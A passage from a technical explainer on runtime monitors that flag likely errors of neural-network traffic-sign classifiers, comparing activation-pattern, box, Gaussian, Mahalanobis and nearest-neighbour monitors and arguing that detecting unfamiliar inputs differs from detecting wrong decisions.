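| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 766 | 82 | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 201 | 44 | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 60 | 19 | 16% | 1.01% |

As γ grows from 0 to 2, the number of caught errors falls by 77%, from 82 to 19, and recall falls in proportion. Precision triples because false alarms fall even more, by 94%, from 684 to 41.

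Raising γ also made the monitor miss errors it had previously caught. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 removed 527 false alarms and lost 38 caught errors, or about 14 false alarms removed for each additional missed error. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 removed 116 false alarms and lost 25 caught errors, or fewer than five for each. The second step was therefore a much worse trade-off, even though precision improved again. On the stop signs, going from γ = 0 to γ = 3 removed 66 false alarms and lost only two caught errors, but counts this small could easily have come out differently with other signs.

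The last column gives the share of accepted decisions that were wrong. Without a monitor, 1.19% of the digit network's decisions were wrong. At γ = 2, 1.01% of the decisions that the monitor accepted were still wrong, so a system that relied on them would have been only slightly safer. At γ = 0 the rate fell to 0.40%, about a third of the original, but the system could not have used the 7.66% of decisions that the monitor rejected.

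Cheng and colleagues chose γ so that an alarm would probably mean an error. This criterion depends only on precision and favours large zones. It suits an engineer who wants few interruptions, or who collects alarms to find where the training data are thin. But if the monitor is meant to stop wrong decisions from reaching the brakes, recall matters at least as much, and the criterion can lead to the wrong γ.

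### Did the monitor catch a "significant portion" of the errors?

Cheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the monitors can report a "significant portion" of misclassifications with a small false-positive rate, and they kept this abstract in the version for the 2019 DATE conference. That portion is the monitors' recall, which the published results don't include. Whether the claim holds depends on γ.

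For the digits, the monitor caught 69% of the errors at γ = 0 and flagged 6.9% of the correct decisions. At γ = 2, the setting that Cheng and colleagues discuss in detail, it caught 16% of the errors and flagged 0.4% of the correct decisions. No single γ achieved both the 69% detection rate and the 0.4% false-positive rate. For the traffic signs at γ = 3, the monitor caught up to 75% of the errors and flagged about 2% of the correct decisions. This result better fits the claim that the monitor catches a significant portion of errors with a small false-positive rate, but it depends on a handful of errors.

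Cheng later wrote that false alarms caused by slight changes in the input had also hindered the practical use of such monitors.

The abstract also refers to a test set, but the results come from the validation images that Cheng and colleagues used to compare values of γ. A setting that looks best on one set of images tends to do somewhat worse on new ones. This problem arose in the 2011 GTSRB competition, when a few teams submitted many versions of the same method, apparently with small adjustments. Stallkamp and colleagues limited the number of submissions because tuning a method on the test images biases the result. The bias is probably modest here because there were only three or four values of γ to choose from, but a separate test set would have removed it.

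### The front-car selector

The same 2018 paper includes a case closer to driving. A car with automated highway driving must identify the front car, which is the vehicle ahead that it should follow. In the system that Cheng and colleagues describe, one component draws a box around each vehicle in the camera image, and another finds the lane. A neural network then uses the boxes and lane information to select the front car or indicate that there is none.

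Cheng and colleagues applied their monitor to this network but gave no figures for it, such as accuracy, γ or the number of alarms. The case study shows that the method can be connected to such a system, but not how many errors it finds there.

The paper on their software toolkit describes the selector in more detail. The selector has room for up to ten boxes, and unused places are marked as empty. Cheng and colleagues use it to demonstrate formal verification by searching for inputs that would make the network select an empty place. They report no monitoring results in that paper either.

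Figures would have been useful, because the selector differs from a sign classifier in ways that could make monitoring harder. Its classes are positions in a list, so the zone for "box 3" would contain every training scene in which the front car was third, and these scenes may have little else in common. The selector also doesn't receive the camera image. If the vehicle detector misses a motorcycle, the selector's input looks like an ordinary scene with one fewer vehicle, and its activation pattern may be one already seen in training.

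### What would a convincing repeat need?

A repeat on GTSRB should cover all 43 classes and check each image against the zone of the class that the network predicts, as the monitor would in a car. The test would then include both missed and falsely reported stop signs and show which errors the monitor catches. It should also use different physical signs to record the patterns, to choose γ and to run the final test.

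Researchers need roughly 100 independent errors to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. At the 2018 network's error rate, GTSRB's 12,630 test images would yield about 410 errors, but these would come in clusters because the images show only 421 physical signs. A modern network would make only about 13 errors. Researchers could train several networks from different random starting points, but those networks may well fail on the same signs.

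Confidence intervals should treat the physical sign, not the image, as the unit. This is hard to do with the official test set because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled it and removed the information about which images show the same sign. The Institut für Neuroinformatik says on the benchmark's website that the training archive keeps the images of each sign together, so researchers could hold out whole signs from it.

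The monitor also needs to be compared with a simpler method, such as flagging the decisions with the lowest softmax confidence, set to raise the same number of alarms. Cheng and colleagues note that a network may be highly confident about an image that the monitor flags, but they do not report how often this happened. If the 11 flagged images were also the ones with the lowest confidence, the monitor provided no information beyond the network's own output.

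The choices of layer and neurons also need comparing, since Cheng and colleagues tested only one layer per network and, for the stop sign, one selection of neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, the overview that Cheng co-wrote in 2023, states that the methods it presents still leave open which layer to monitor.

Altered images would be a useful separate test of the monitor. The toolkit can alter a traffic-sign image in seven ways. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, random noise cut the network's confidence in an "end of no overtaking" sign from 100% to 16.6%. They measured only the classifier's response, so it is unknown whether the monitor would have flagged the image.

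No exact repeat of the stop-sign experiment appears to have been published, although later studies test related monitors on all of GTSRB. The public code from Cheng and colleagues provides the material for a repeat, including worked examples of runtime monitoring for GTSRB and MNIST.

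## What other measures of similarity have been tried?

On/off patterns don't record how strongly a neuron responds. Since 2018, researchers have built several monitors that use the neurons' output values. Some check whether each value lies within a range seen in training, and others measure how far the whole list of values is from those seen in training.

### Boxes around the recorded values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. For two neurons, these limits form a rectangle. For 84 neurons they form its counterpart in 84 dimensions, hence the name "box monitor". Engineers build it as follows:

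1. As for the on/off monitor, they use only correctly classified training images, sorted by class, but they record the neurons' values.
2. Within each class, they group similar lists of values with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each list to the nearest one. They raise k until another group improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold, τ (tau).
3. For each group, or cluster, they store the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ of every neuron i.
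4. If the boxes are too tight, they enlarge them by a fixed percentage.

While the car drives, the monitor accepts a decision if at least one box of the predicted class satisfies lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every neuron i.

The clusters matter because a single box around scattered points is mostly empty, and the monitor would accept anything in the empty part. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures this empty space by dividing the single box into equal cells. In its example with five points, the single box has 25 cells, and two smaller boxes around the same points touch only seven of them.

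A box stores two numbers per neuron, regardless of how many images were used to build it. One box for each of the 43 kinds of sign, on a layer of 84 neurons, requires 7,224 numbers. The on/off monitor needs much more memory. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build one on the same 84-neuron layer for comparison, the program ran out of its 8 GB of memory while constructing the formula. Cheng and colleagues had monitored 21 of that layer's neurons. The box monitor took 9.2 seconds to check all 12,630 GTSRB test images on a laptop, or about 0.7 milliseconds per image, even though it monitored several layers.

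In the GTSRB experiment, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the 43 classes, reporting results for up to 20, and tested them on images of all 43. The networks necessarily misclassify every image from the remaining classes, so the test mostly measures how well the monitor detects new kinds of sign rather than ordinary mistakes. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class on average, which was too few for the boxes to cover the normal variation. They therefore used coarser clusters than on their other datasets (τ = 0.3 instead of 0.07) and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

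They also tried other shapes on handwritten digits. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons differ in their range. "Octagons", which are boxes with additional limits on pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes on four layers detected more than octagons on one layer and raised fewer false alarms.

### Two propositions about boxes

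Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. The first is that it always accepts the network's decision on an image that was used to build the boxes. The on/off monitor also does this.

The second proposition concerns boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct decision, so there are no false alarms, and any alarm proves that the image does not belong to the predicted class. This would be a much stronger guarantee than the one Cheng and colleagues give.

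Nobody can check the condition, because engineers would have to know how the network responds to every stop sign the car could ever meet, in any light and from any angle. Even if the last thousand images did not enlarge a box, the next one might. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by adding the test images to the boxes and then testing on the same images. The false alarms disappeared, as the first proposition implies they would. The larger boxes also often detected almost as many novel inputs as before, which is more informative.

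A rough calculation shows how far boxes on GTSRB are likely to be from convergence. Suppose that a neuron's values vary continuously and that n training images are independent. Each of the n + 1 images, including the next one, is equally likely to have the highest value, and the same is true of the lowest. The next image therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1). GTSRB has 912 training images per class on average, so with 84 neurons and one box per class, an image has on average

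84 × 2/913 ≈ 0.18

neurons out of range, and up to 18% of correct decisions could cause a false alarm. Neurons that are often off reduce this figure, because their lowest recorded value is already zero. But the images are not independent, and 912 images show only about 30 physical signs. With 30 independent images, about five of the 84 neurons would be out of range on average. Clustering makes the problem worse, since each box then rests on fewer images.

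Convergence would not help with missed errors either. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a decision can be wrong even when the values fall inside a box, and the same is true of on/off patterns.

### Gaussian ranges and a vote

The limits of a box depend entirely on the most extreme images. A single overexposed sign can stretch a range far beyond the values that the network usually produces. In 2021, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, replaced the extremes with the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each neuron's values for each class. The accepted range is

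[μ − kσ, μ + kσ],

with k close to 2. If the values follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, this range contains about 95% of them.

A monitor that required all neurons to be in range would raise too many false alarms to be useful. With 84 neurons, about four are out of range even on an ordinary image, and if the neurons were independent, only 1.3% of ordinary images would have all 84 in range. The monitor therefore counts the neurons whose values are normal for the predicted class and raises an alarm if the count falls below a threshold. Engineers can set this threshold on held-out images so that a chosen share of correct decisions passes.

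This monitor also stores two numbers per neuron and class, but it doesn't capture how the activity of different neurons is related. If two neurons are never active together in training, the monitor doesn't flag it as unusual when they later are. The bell curve is only an approximation. Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of sample neurons and found that it fit some well and others less well.

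Hashemi and colleagues compared their Gaussian monitor with the box monitor in the experiment with known and unknown classes, choosing thresholds that gave both monitors similar false alarm rates. On most datasets, the Gaussian monitor detected about as many unknown images as the box monitor, or more. They define the "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are false, and in some GTSRB runs it was roughly 60% for both monitors. They call the occasionally high rates problematic for industrial use.

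### Where the three monitors disagree

Suppose that the monitored layer has only two neurons and that there are twelve training images of stop signs. Eight of them produce the values (2, 0), three produce (0, 4), and one unusually bright sign produces (8, 0). The three monitors summarise these images differently:

- The on/off monitor, with γ = 0, stores the patterns 10 and 01.
- A single box accepts values from 0 to 8 for the first neuron and from 0 to 4 for the second.
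- For the first neuron, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so the Gaussian range with k = 2 runs from −2 to 6. For the second, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.7, so the range runs from −2.5 to 4.5. Both neurons have to vote in favour.

The network then classifies four new images as stop signs:

| Values of the new image | On/off pattern | Box | Gaussian range |
|---|---|---|---|
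| (2, 3) | alarm | accepted | accepted |
| (7, 0) | accepted | accepted | alarm |
| (0, 4.3) | accepted | alarm | accepted |
| (20, 0) | accepted | alarm | alarm |

The three monitors disagree on every image. In the first, both neurons are on, which never happened in training, but each value is normal by itself. In the second, the value 7 is within the box only because of the one bright sign. The third image's value is slightly above the highest recorded value and the fourth's is 2.5 times as high, but a monitor that records only "on" cannot detect this.

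The settings matter as much as the type of monitor. With γ = 1, the on/off monitor accepts all four images, since every possible pattern is within one flip of 10 or 01. If the box monitor uses two clusters, one for the nine images with the second neuron off and one for the other three, it flags (2, 3) as well. But because the first neuron was never between 0 and 2 in training, it also flags (1, 0), which the single box accepts.

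### Clustered Gaussian ranges on GTSRB

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the Gaussian and box methods. It clusters the values of each class, as the box method does, then computes a Gaussian range per neuron for each cluster. A new image needs enough votes in one of the nearest clusters of the predicted class.

Their experiment is closer to a car's needs than the earlier ones, because it measures how many wrong decisions the monitor flags, including mistakes on ordinary GTSRB images. They removed all unfamiliar images that the network classified correctly. They also set every monitor's threshold so that 90% of the correct decisions on ordinary images passed without an alarm, which fixes the false alarm rate at 10%. The recall on GTSRB was as follows:

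| Wrong decisions on | Clustered Gaussian, three clusters | Same layer, no clusters | Earlier Gaussian monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 49.93% | 21.65% | 41.13% |
| Blurred images | 38.68% | 20.82% | 28.72% |
| Images with random (Gaussian) noise | 44.45% | 27.90% | 42.07% |
| Images with changed lighting | 65.47% | 46.28% | 50.69% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 62.83% | 36.44% | 49.14% |

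On ordinary images, the new monitor flagged 49.93% of the errors, compared with 41.13% for the earlier one. Clustering alone cannot account for this difference, because the new monitor uses the 84-neuron layer before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, while the earlier one uses the 240-neuron layer after the ReLU. On the same 84 neurons, clustering raised the share of errors flagged from 21.65% to 49.93%. Hashemi and colleagues don't report a figure for clustering on the 240-neuron layer, so they may not have tested the best combination.

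A monitor can flag many more errors if it reads values before the ReLU instead of after it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the clustered monitor flagged 21.71% of ordinary errors with the values before the ReLU and 1.58% with those after it. One likely reason is that the ReLU turns all negative values into zeros, which removes information and makes the values fit a bell curve less well.

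A recall of 50% sounds respectable, but a false alarm rate of 10% is high for a classifier that is usually right. Hashemi and colleagues do not report their network's accuracy. At an assumed error rate of 3.27%, which is that of the 2018 traffic-sign network, 10,000 ordinary images would contain 327 errors and 9,673 correct decisions. The monitor would flag 163 of the errors and 967 of the correct decisions, so only

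163 / (163 + 967) ≈ 14%

of its alarms would concern errors. That is still about four times better than flagging images at random. The monitor would interrupt the classifier on about one image in nine, and the error rate among the accepted decisions would fall from 3.27% to 1.85%.

The real error rate in the experiment may have been higher. The smallest number of errors that fits all three percentages for ordinary images is 693, of which the monitors would have flagged 346, 150 and 285. If these errors came from the 12,630 official test images, the network was wrong 5.5% of the time, and about 22% of the new monitor's alarms were for actual errors. By the same inference, the new monitor flagged 61 more errors than the earlier one, and the benchmark contains about that many images of two physical signs. A test on other signs would be needed to establish that the advantage is real.

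### Recording the network's mistakes

All the monitors above discard the training images that the network misclassified. Wu and colleagues use them to build a second set of boxes for each class, from images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor then has three possible results:

- It accepts the decision if the new values lie only in a box of correct decisions.
- It reports "uncertain" if they lie both in a box of correct decisions and in a box of wrong ones.
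- It rejects the decision in all other cases.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the network had also mistaken two other signs for stop signs, with values (3, 0) and (5, 0). A new image with values (4, 0) would now be uncertain, while (7, 0) would still pass. If many results are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate right from wrong decisions in that layer. Engineers can tell which by making the clusters smaller and checking whether the overlap disappears.

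Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 pictures of clothes. Most settings produced very few false alarms but many missed inputs. Smaller clusters reduced the misses and often eliminated the uncertain results. However, Wu and colleagues warn that a cluster may shrink to a single image, and its box then represents only that image.

The idea may be hard to apply to traffic signs, because it needs recorded mistakes. At its training accuracy, the 2018 network would make only about eight mistakes on GTSRB's training images, too few to build boxes for 43 classes. Engineers could collect mistakes on separate sign images instead, but they would need many more labelled ones.

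### Tolerating small changes in the image

Enlarging every box by 10%, or every set of patterns by γ flips, treats all neurons alike, even though some react much more strongly than others to a slight change in light. Cheng therefore calculates in advance how much each neuron could change.

The engineer chooses an earlier layer, or the image itself, and a number Δ (delta). For each training image, the program assumes that every value in that layer or image may be off by up to Δ in either direction, and calculates a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ for the value of each monitored neuron j. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, and a = 3 and b = 5 for some training image, its value is 1. With Δ = 0.5, a lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and b between 4.5 and 5.5, so the neuron's value can be anything from 2 × 2.5 − 5.5 = −0.5 to 2 × 3.5 − 4.5 = 2.5.

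A box monitor stores the lowest lⱼ and the highest uⱼ over all training images. In an on/off monitor, a neuron whose limits are on opposite sides of zero gets a dash, which means either state is acceptable. In the example, the neuron was on, but a small change could have turned it off.

Cheng proves that such a monitor never raises an alarm for an image whose values at the chosen layer are all within Δ of those of a training image. This guarantee doesn't cover every change that looks small. If the chosen layer is the image itself, shifting the sign by one pixel can change the pixels along its edges by far more than Δ. The calculated limits also tend to be wider than necessary, particularly when there are many layers between the chosen layer and the monitored one, because the method assumes the worst case for each neuron separately. If the limits are too wide, the monitor hardly ever raises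 an alarm.

Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that suggests points for the vehicle to steer towards. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track roughly as often as before, though Cheng gives no detection rates. Some of the other monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings at all.

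The same paper describes a compromise between on/off patterns and boxes that records which of four intervals each neuron's value lies in. This takes two yes-or-no variables per neuron instead of one. All 84 neurons of the traffic-sign network would need 168 variables, close to the limit of about 200 that Cheng and colleagues gave for decision diagrams.

### Mahalanobis distance

Boxes and Gaussian ranges consider one neuron at a time. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account which neurons tend to rise and fall together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it from the list of values f(x) that an image x produces in a late layer. From the training images they calculate the mean list μ_c for each class c. They also calculate one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which contains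 the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance to class c is

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

and the alarm score is the smallest d_c(x) over all classes. For a single neuron, the formula reduces to (v − μ)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise together. If both are 1 above their means, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, it is 20. A Gaussian range with k = 2 would accept both cases.

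For 43 classes and 84 neurons, the monitor stores 3,612 numbers for the means and 7,056 for the matrix. All classes share one matrix, so the monitor doesn't account for differences in spread between them. It applies the same standard to a kind of sign that varies a lot, perhaps because it often stands in the shade, as to one that always looks the same. The score also doesn't depend on the network's decision. If the network classifies a 30 sign as an 80 but the image is close to the average 30 sign, the smallest distance is still small and the monitor raises no alarm. An engineer could avoid this by using only the distance to the predicted class.

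Using the distance alone, Lee and colleagues detected 54.5% of the house-number pictures shown to a CIFAR-10 network, while accepting 95% of the familiar pictures. A score based on softmax confidence detected 32.5%. Two additions to the distance method raised its detection rate to 96.4%. One combines distances from several layers, and the other alters each image slightly to reduce its distance before measuring it again. The second requires further passes through the network, which add delay in a moving car.

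Hashemi and colleagues also tested this kind of distance in 2024, though only on CIFAR-10. It flagged 24.2% of the errors on ordinary images, compared with 21.7% for the clustered ranges. Splitting each class into three clusters reduced the share flagged to 16.2%, possibly because this left fewer images to estimate each matrix.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud with the shape of a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked this assumption with a statistical test and found that it did not hold for their network. Their own method needs no assumption about the shape. It divides each list of values by its length,

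z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖,

and stores the result for every training image. For a new image, it calculates the distance to all the stored lists, sorts them, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest, r_k = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, as the alarm score. The threshold is the value that lets, for example, 95% of familiar images pass.

This method keeps far more detail than the others. For GTSRB's 39,209 training images and 84 neurons, it would store about 3.3 million numbers, which take up only about 13 megabytes. Dividing each vector by its length discards how strong the response was, so (2, 0) and (20, 0) become the same point. The search also ignores class labels, so neighbours from any class can support a decision.

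The choice of k needs care on GTSRB because each physical sign appears in about 30 frames. With k = 20, all the nearest neighbours could be frames of one sign. With k = 50, the value that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, frames of at least two signs have to be similar to the input.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances on the same network, with each monitor set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Across five sets of unfamiliar pictures, the nearest-neighbour monitor wrongly accepted an average of 29%, and the Mahalanobis monitor 38%. The Mahalanobis monitor did better on three of the sets but much worse on the other two, where it accepted 68% and 84% of the pictures. The better choice therefore depends on what the car will encounter, which nobody knows in advance.

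### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly repairs known weaknesses of these monitors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the value lists vary greatly in length, which contradicts the assumption of a shared bell curve. They divide each list by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, as the nearest-neighbour method does, and report consistent improvements on 44 image networks. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to all classes instead of only the smallest. A familiar image tends to be close to one class and far from the others, so its distances are widely spread.

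*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* replaces the box monitor's yes or no with a score. The simplest version counts how many values lie outside their range for each box of the predicted class and uses the lowest count as the score. In the two-neuron example with two clusters, (2, 3) has a score of 1, because only the second neuron's value is outside the nearer box. Another version adds up the scores for all classes, weighted by the network's softmax shares, so that the result does not depend on a single class when several have similar shares.

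The method can also monitor earlier layers. For each convolutional filter, it records the lowest and highest response and the share of positions where the filter is on. On CIFAR-100, adding the last three of these layers raised the AUROC for pictures very different from the training data from 83.5% to 90.0%, but lowered it for similar pictures from 79.6% to 77.1%. An unknown traffic sign resembles the known ones in edges and colours, so a traffic-sign monitor might gain little from early layers.

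Box monitors are also used outside driving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies one to a network that finds runways for landing aircraft, and *LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses boxes to detect questions outside the subject a language model was fine-tuned on. The language-model boxes must also accept paraphrases of familiar questions, much as a sign monitor must accept a familiar sign in new lighting.

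Apparently nobody has published a test of these newer variants on traffic signs. However, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) tested the original Mahalanobis distance on GTSRB in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*. It separated traffic signs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 99.23%. Softmax confidence alone reached 98.96%, because the unfamiliar images were random noise and photographs of subjects such as rooms, landscapes and wildlife. It is much easier to tell a 30 sign from a living room than from an 80 sign, and the experiment did not measure how well the distance detects when a classifier mistakes one real sign for another.

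## Does resemblance to the training data show that a decision is correct?

A monitor that compares a decision with the training data measures how familiar the input is, but the car needs a check on whether the decision is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers too often treat familiarity as a substitute for correctness because they assume that a network correctly classifies whatever its training data contain. Researchers have labelled test images, so they can directly count how many wrong decisions a monitor flags, and Guérin and colleagues see no reason to score it on anything else.

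### The in-distribution domain and the model scope

Let f be the network, and let Ω(x) be the true answer for an input x. The model scope is the set of inputs that the network gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor would flag exactly these inputs. Each network has its own scope. A second network trained on the same images will probably make different mistakes, so it needs a different monitor.

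The in-distribution domain, D_ID, contains all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data, and all other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). D_ID depends only on the data, not on the network trained on them.

The two sets overlap a great deal, because networks usually do well on images like those in their training data. But they differ in two ways:

- The network can be right about an unfamiliar input. It may recognise a stop sign half covered in snow although no training image shows snow. A good OOD detector flags this decision anyway, which lowers availability, the share of the time in which the classifier delivers a usable answer.
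- The network can be wrong about a familiar input, which is an in-distribution error. It may read a clean, well-lit 30 sign as an 80. A good OOD detector accepts this decision, and the car acts on the wrong limit.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, also from 2022, comes to a similar conclusion by redefining "in-distribution" to include only images that resemble those on which the network's answer matches the human label.

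### A perfect detector and the speed limits

Suppose that a car's classifier handles 10,000 images of signs, and that a detector flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. The counts in this example are invented:

| Images | Number | Right | Wrong | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signs in ordinary conditions | 9,900 | 9,801 | 99 | accepts all |
| Known signs in unusually thick fog | 60 | 45 | 15 | flags all |
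| New kinds of sign | 40 | 0 | 40 | flags all |

The detector identifies OOD images with 100% recall and precision. However, it catches only 55 of the classifier's 154 errors, a recall of 36%, and 45 of its 100 alarms are for correct decisions. If 70 of the 99 missed errors are confusions between speed limits, no improvement to the detector would help with these, because the images really do resemble the training data.

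Such confusions can be among the worst that a sign classifier makes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* grades the danger of confusions from 0 to 2. Reading a 30 limit as a 50 gets a 2 and reading a 50 as a 30 gets a 1, but an OOD detector accepts both.

A more accurate classifier would give the detector much higher recall, even if the detector flagged exactly the same images. If the classifier were 99.9% accurate in ordinary conditions, there would be about 10 familiar errors instead of 99, and recall would rise to 85%.

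### Where does the training distribution end?

So far the example has assumed that every image is clearly familiar or unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues show how hard it is to draw that line by brightening CIFAR-10's small test photographs. Their network's accuracy fell gradually:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

At a brightness factor of 2, the network makes about three times as many errors as before but still classifies four in five images correctly. The data don't determine whether these images are still in distribution. In the sample pictures, too, resemblance to the training data doesn't always match correctness. The network recognises one cat at all four brightness levels but mistakes one frog for a ship at the original brightness.

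The boundary is clearer for new classes. A picture of a dinosaur, for example, is plainly outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. Some cases are still doubtful, such as a picture of a dog so badly damaged that the dog may no longer be recognisable. Another is the overexposed right-of-way sign from the 2011 GTSRB competition, which by the usual convention is in distribution because it belongs to the benchmark's official test set.

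That convention is a matter of convenience. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that new images almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Strictly, then, only the training images are certain to be in distribution. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes another borderline case, inputs that combine familiar features in a new way. A stop sign at night would be an example if the training data contained stop signs only by day and other signs at night. This image could be called OOD, but we would still want the network to read it correctly.

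Human judgment is also an unreliable way to decide which images are out of distribution, because an image that is hard for a person may be easy for a network. A cleaner definition would call a set of images out of distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 75%, images at brightness factor 2 would be in distribution and those at factor 3 would not. But this definition depends on the network and applies to whole sets, whereas a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

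### The perfect-detector experiment

To find out how much the mismatches matter in practice, Guérin and colleagues used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). GTSRB was not among them. They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets, which makes 27:

- three sets of images from other classes
- three sets of altered test images, made brighter, blurred or pixelated
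- three sets of adversarial attacks, in which small deliberate changes to an image make the network fail.

They ran everything on two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

In the first part of the experiment, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that flags every out-of-distribution (OOD) image and nothing else. They could do this without a real monitor because they knew which set each image came from. They then counted how many of the network's errors the detector flagged.

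New classes are the most favourable setting for such a detector, because the network is wrong about every unfamiliar image and every alarm is therefore justified. Even so, in more than half of the 18 scenarios with new classes, the detector missed over 7% of the network's errors (a recall below 0.93). Recall was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct decisions.

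The figure of 0.93 does not carry over to a road, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. With new classes, the detector misses only the network's ordinary mistakes. If the test has n_new images of new classes and n_fam familiar images, and the network gets a share e of the familiar ones wrong, the recall is

n_new / (n_new + e × n_fam).

For the CIFAR-10 network, e is 6.3%, so the recall is 94% when half the images come from new classes. If only one image in a hundred did, the recall would be 14%. New kinds of sign are rare in traffic, so most of a sign classifier's errors there may well be on signs of known classes.

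### Does the better OOD detector catch more errors?

OOD detection may be an imperfect substitute for error detection but still good enough for choosing between monitors, if those that detect more unfamiliar images also detect more errors. Guérin and colleagues tested this with six monitors. Two of them, the box monitor and the Mahalanobis distance, use values from the network's last inner layer. The other four use the network's outputs: softmax confidence, a related "energy" score, and versions of both computed after capping unusually high values in the last inner layer, a technique called ReAct.

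They used a statistical test to compare every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once for detecting OOD images and once for detecting errors, and the two sets of results differed. The box monitor had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for detecting errors. However, for all monitors except the box monitor, which needs no threshold, they used the threshold with the best balance of recall and precision, and finding it takes labels that an engineer would not have for future images.

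The conflict can also affect how engineers train the classifier. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at separating CIFAR-100 pictures from handwritten digits, but its confidence was a worse guide to which of its CIFAR-100 decisions were wrong. An engineer who compared the two only on OOD detection would therefore have chosen the network whose ordinary mistakes were harder to detect. According to *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, OOD research has gradually moved from detecting unseen classes towards detecting failures.

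### Leaving the network's mistakes out of the monitor

The goal also determines which training images should go into a monitor. It should include all of them if it is meant to recognise the training distribution, but only the correctly classified ones if it is meant to recognise correct decisions. Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues already left misclassified images out of their monitors, and Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of doing so.

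One of their networks misclassified 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In a two-dimensional projection, many of these images lie far from the rest of their class, so a box that includes them is much larger. In the experiment, they used a simple box monitor without clusters. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the monitor's mean recall for errors over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision was 0.68 in both cases, though the statistical test detected a slight loss.

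The gain is small but consistent, and it requires nothing extra. It may be smaller on GTSRB, where the 2018 network made only about eight mistakes on its training data.

### Is unfamiliarity still a useful warning?

Unfamiliarity is still relevant. Cheng argues that a network can be expected to perform well only on inputs similar to its training data, and that a car in open traffic will certainly meet rare events, so it should be able to detect inputs far from those data. The brightness test supports this. At a factor of 4, the network's error rate was 62%, about ten times its rate on the original images. An alarm on such an image is far more likely to coincide with an error than an alarm on a random image.

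Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is easiest to justify for objects from classes that were not in the training data, because the classifier can never label them correctly. Every alarm on such an input is useful, since the input is unfamiliar and the decision is wrong.

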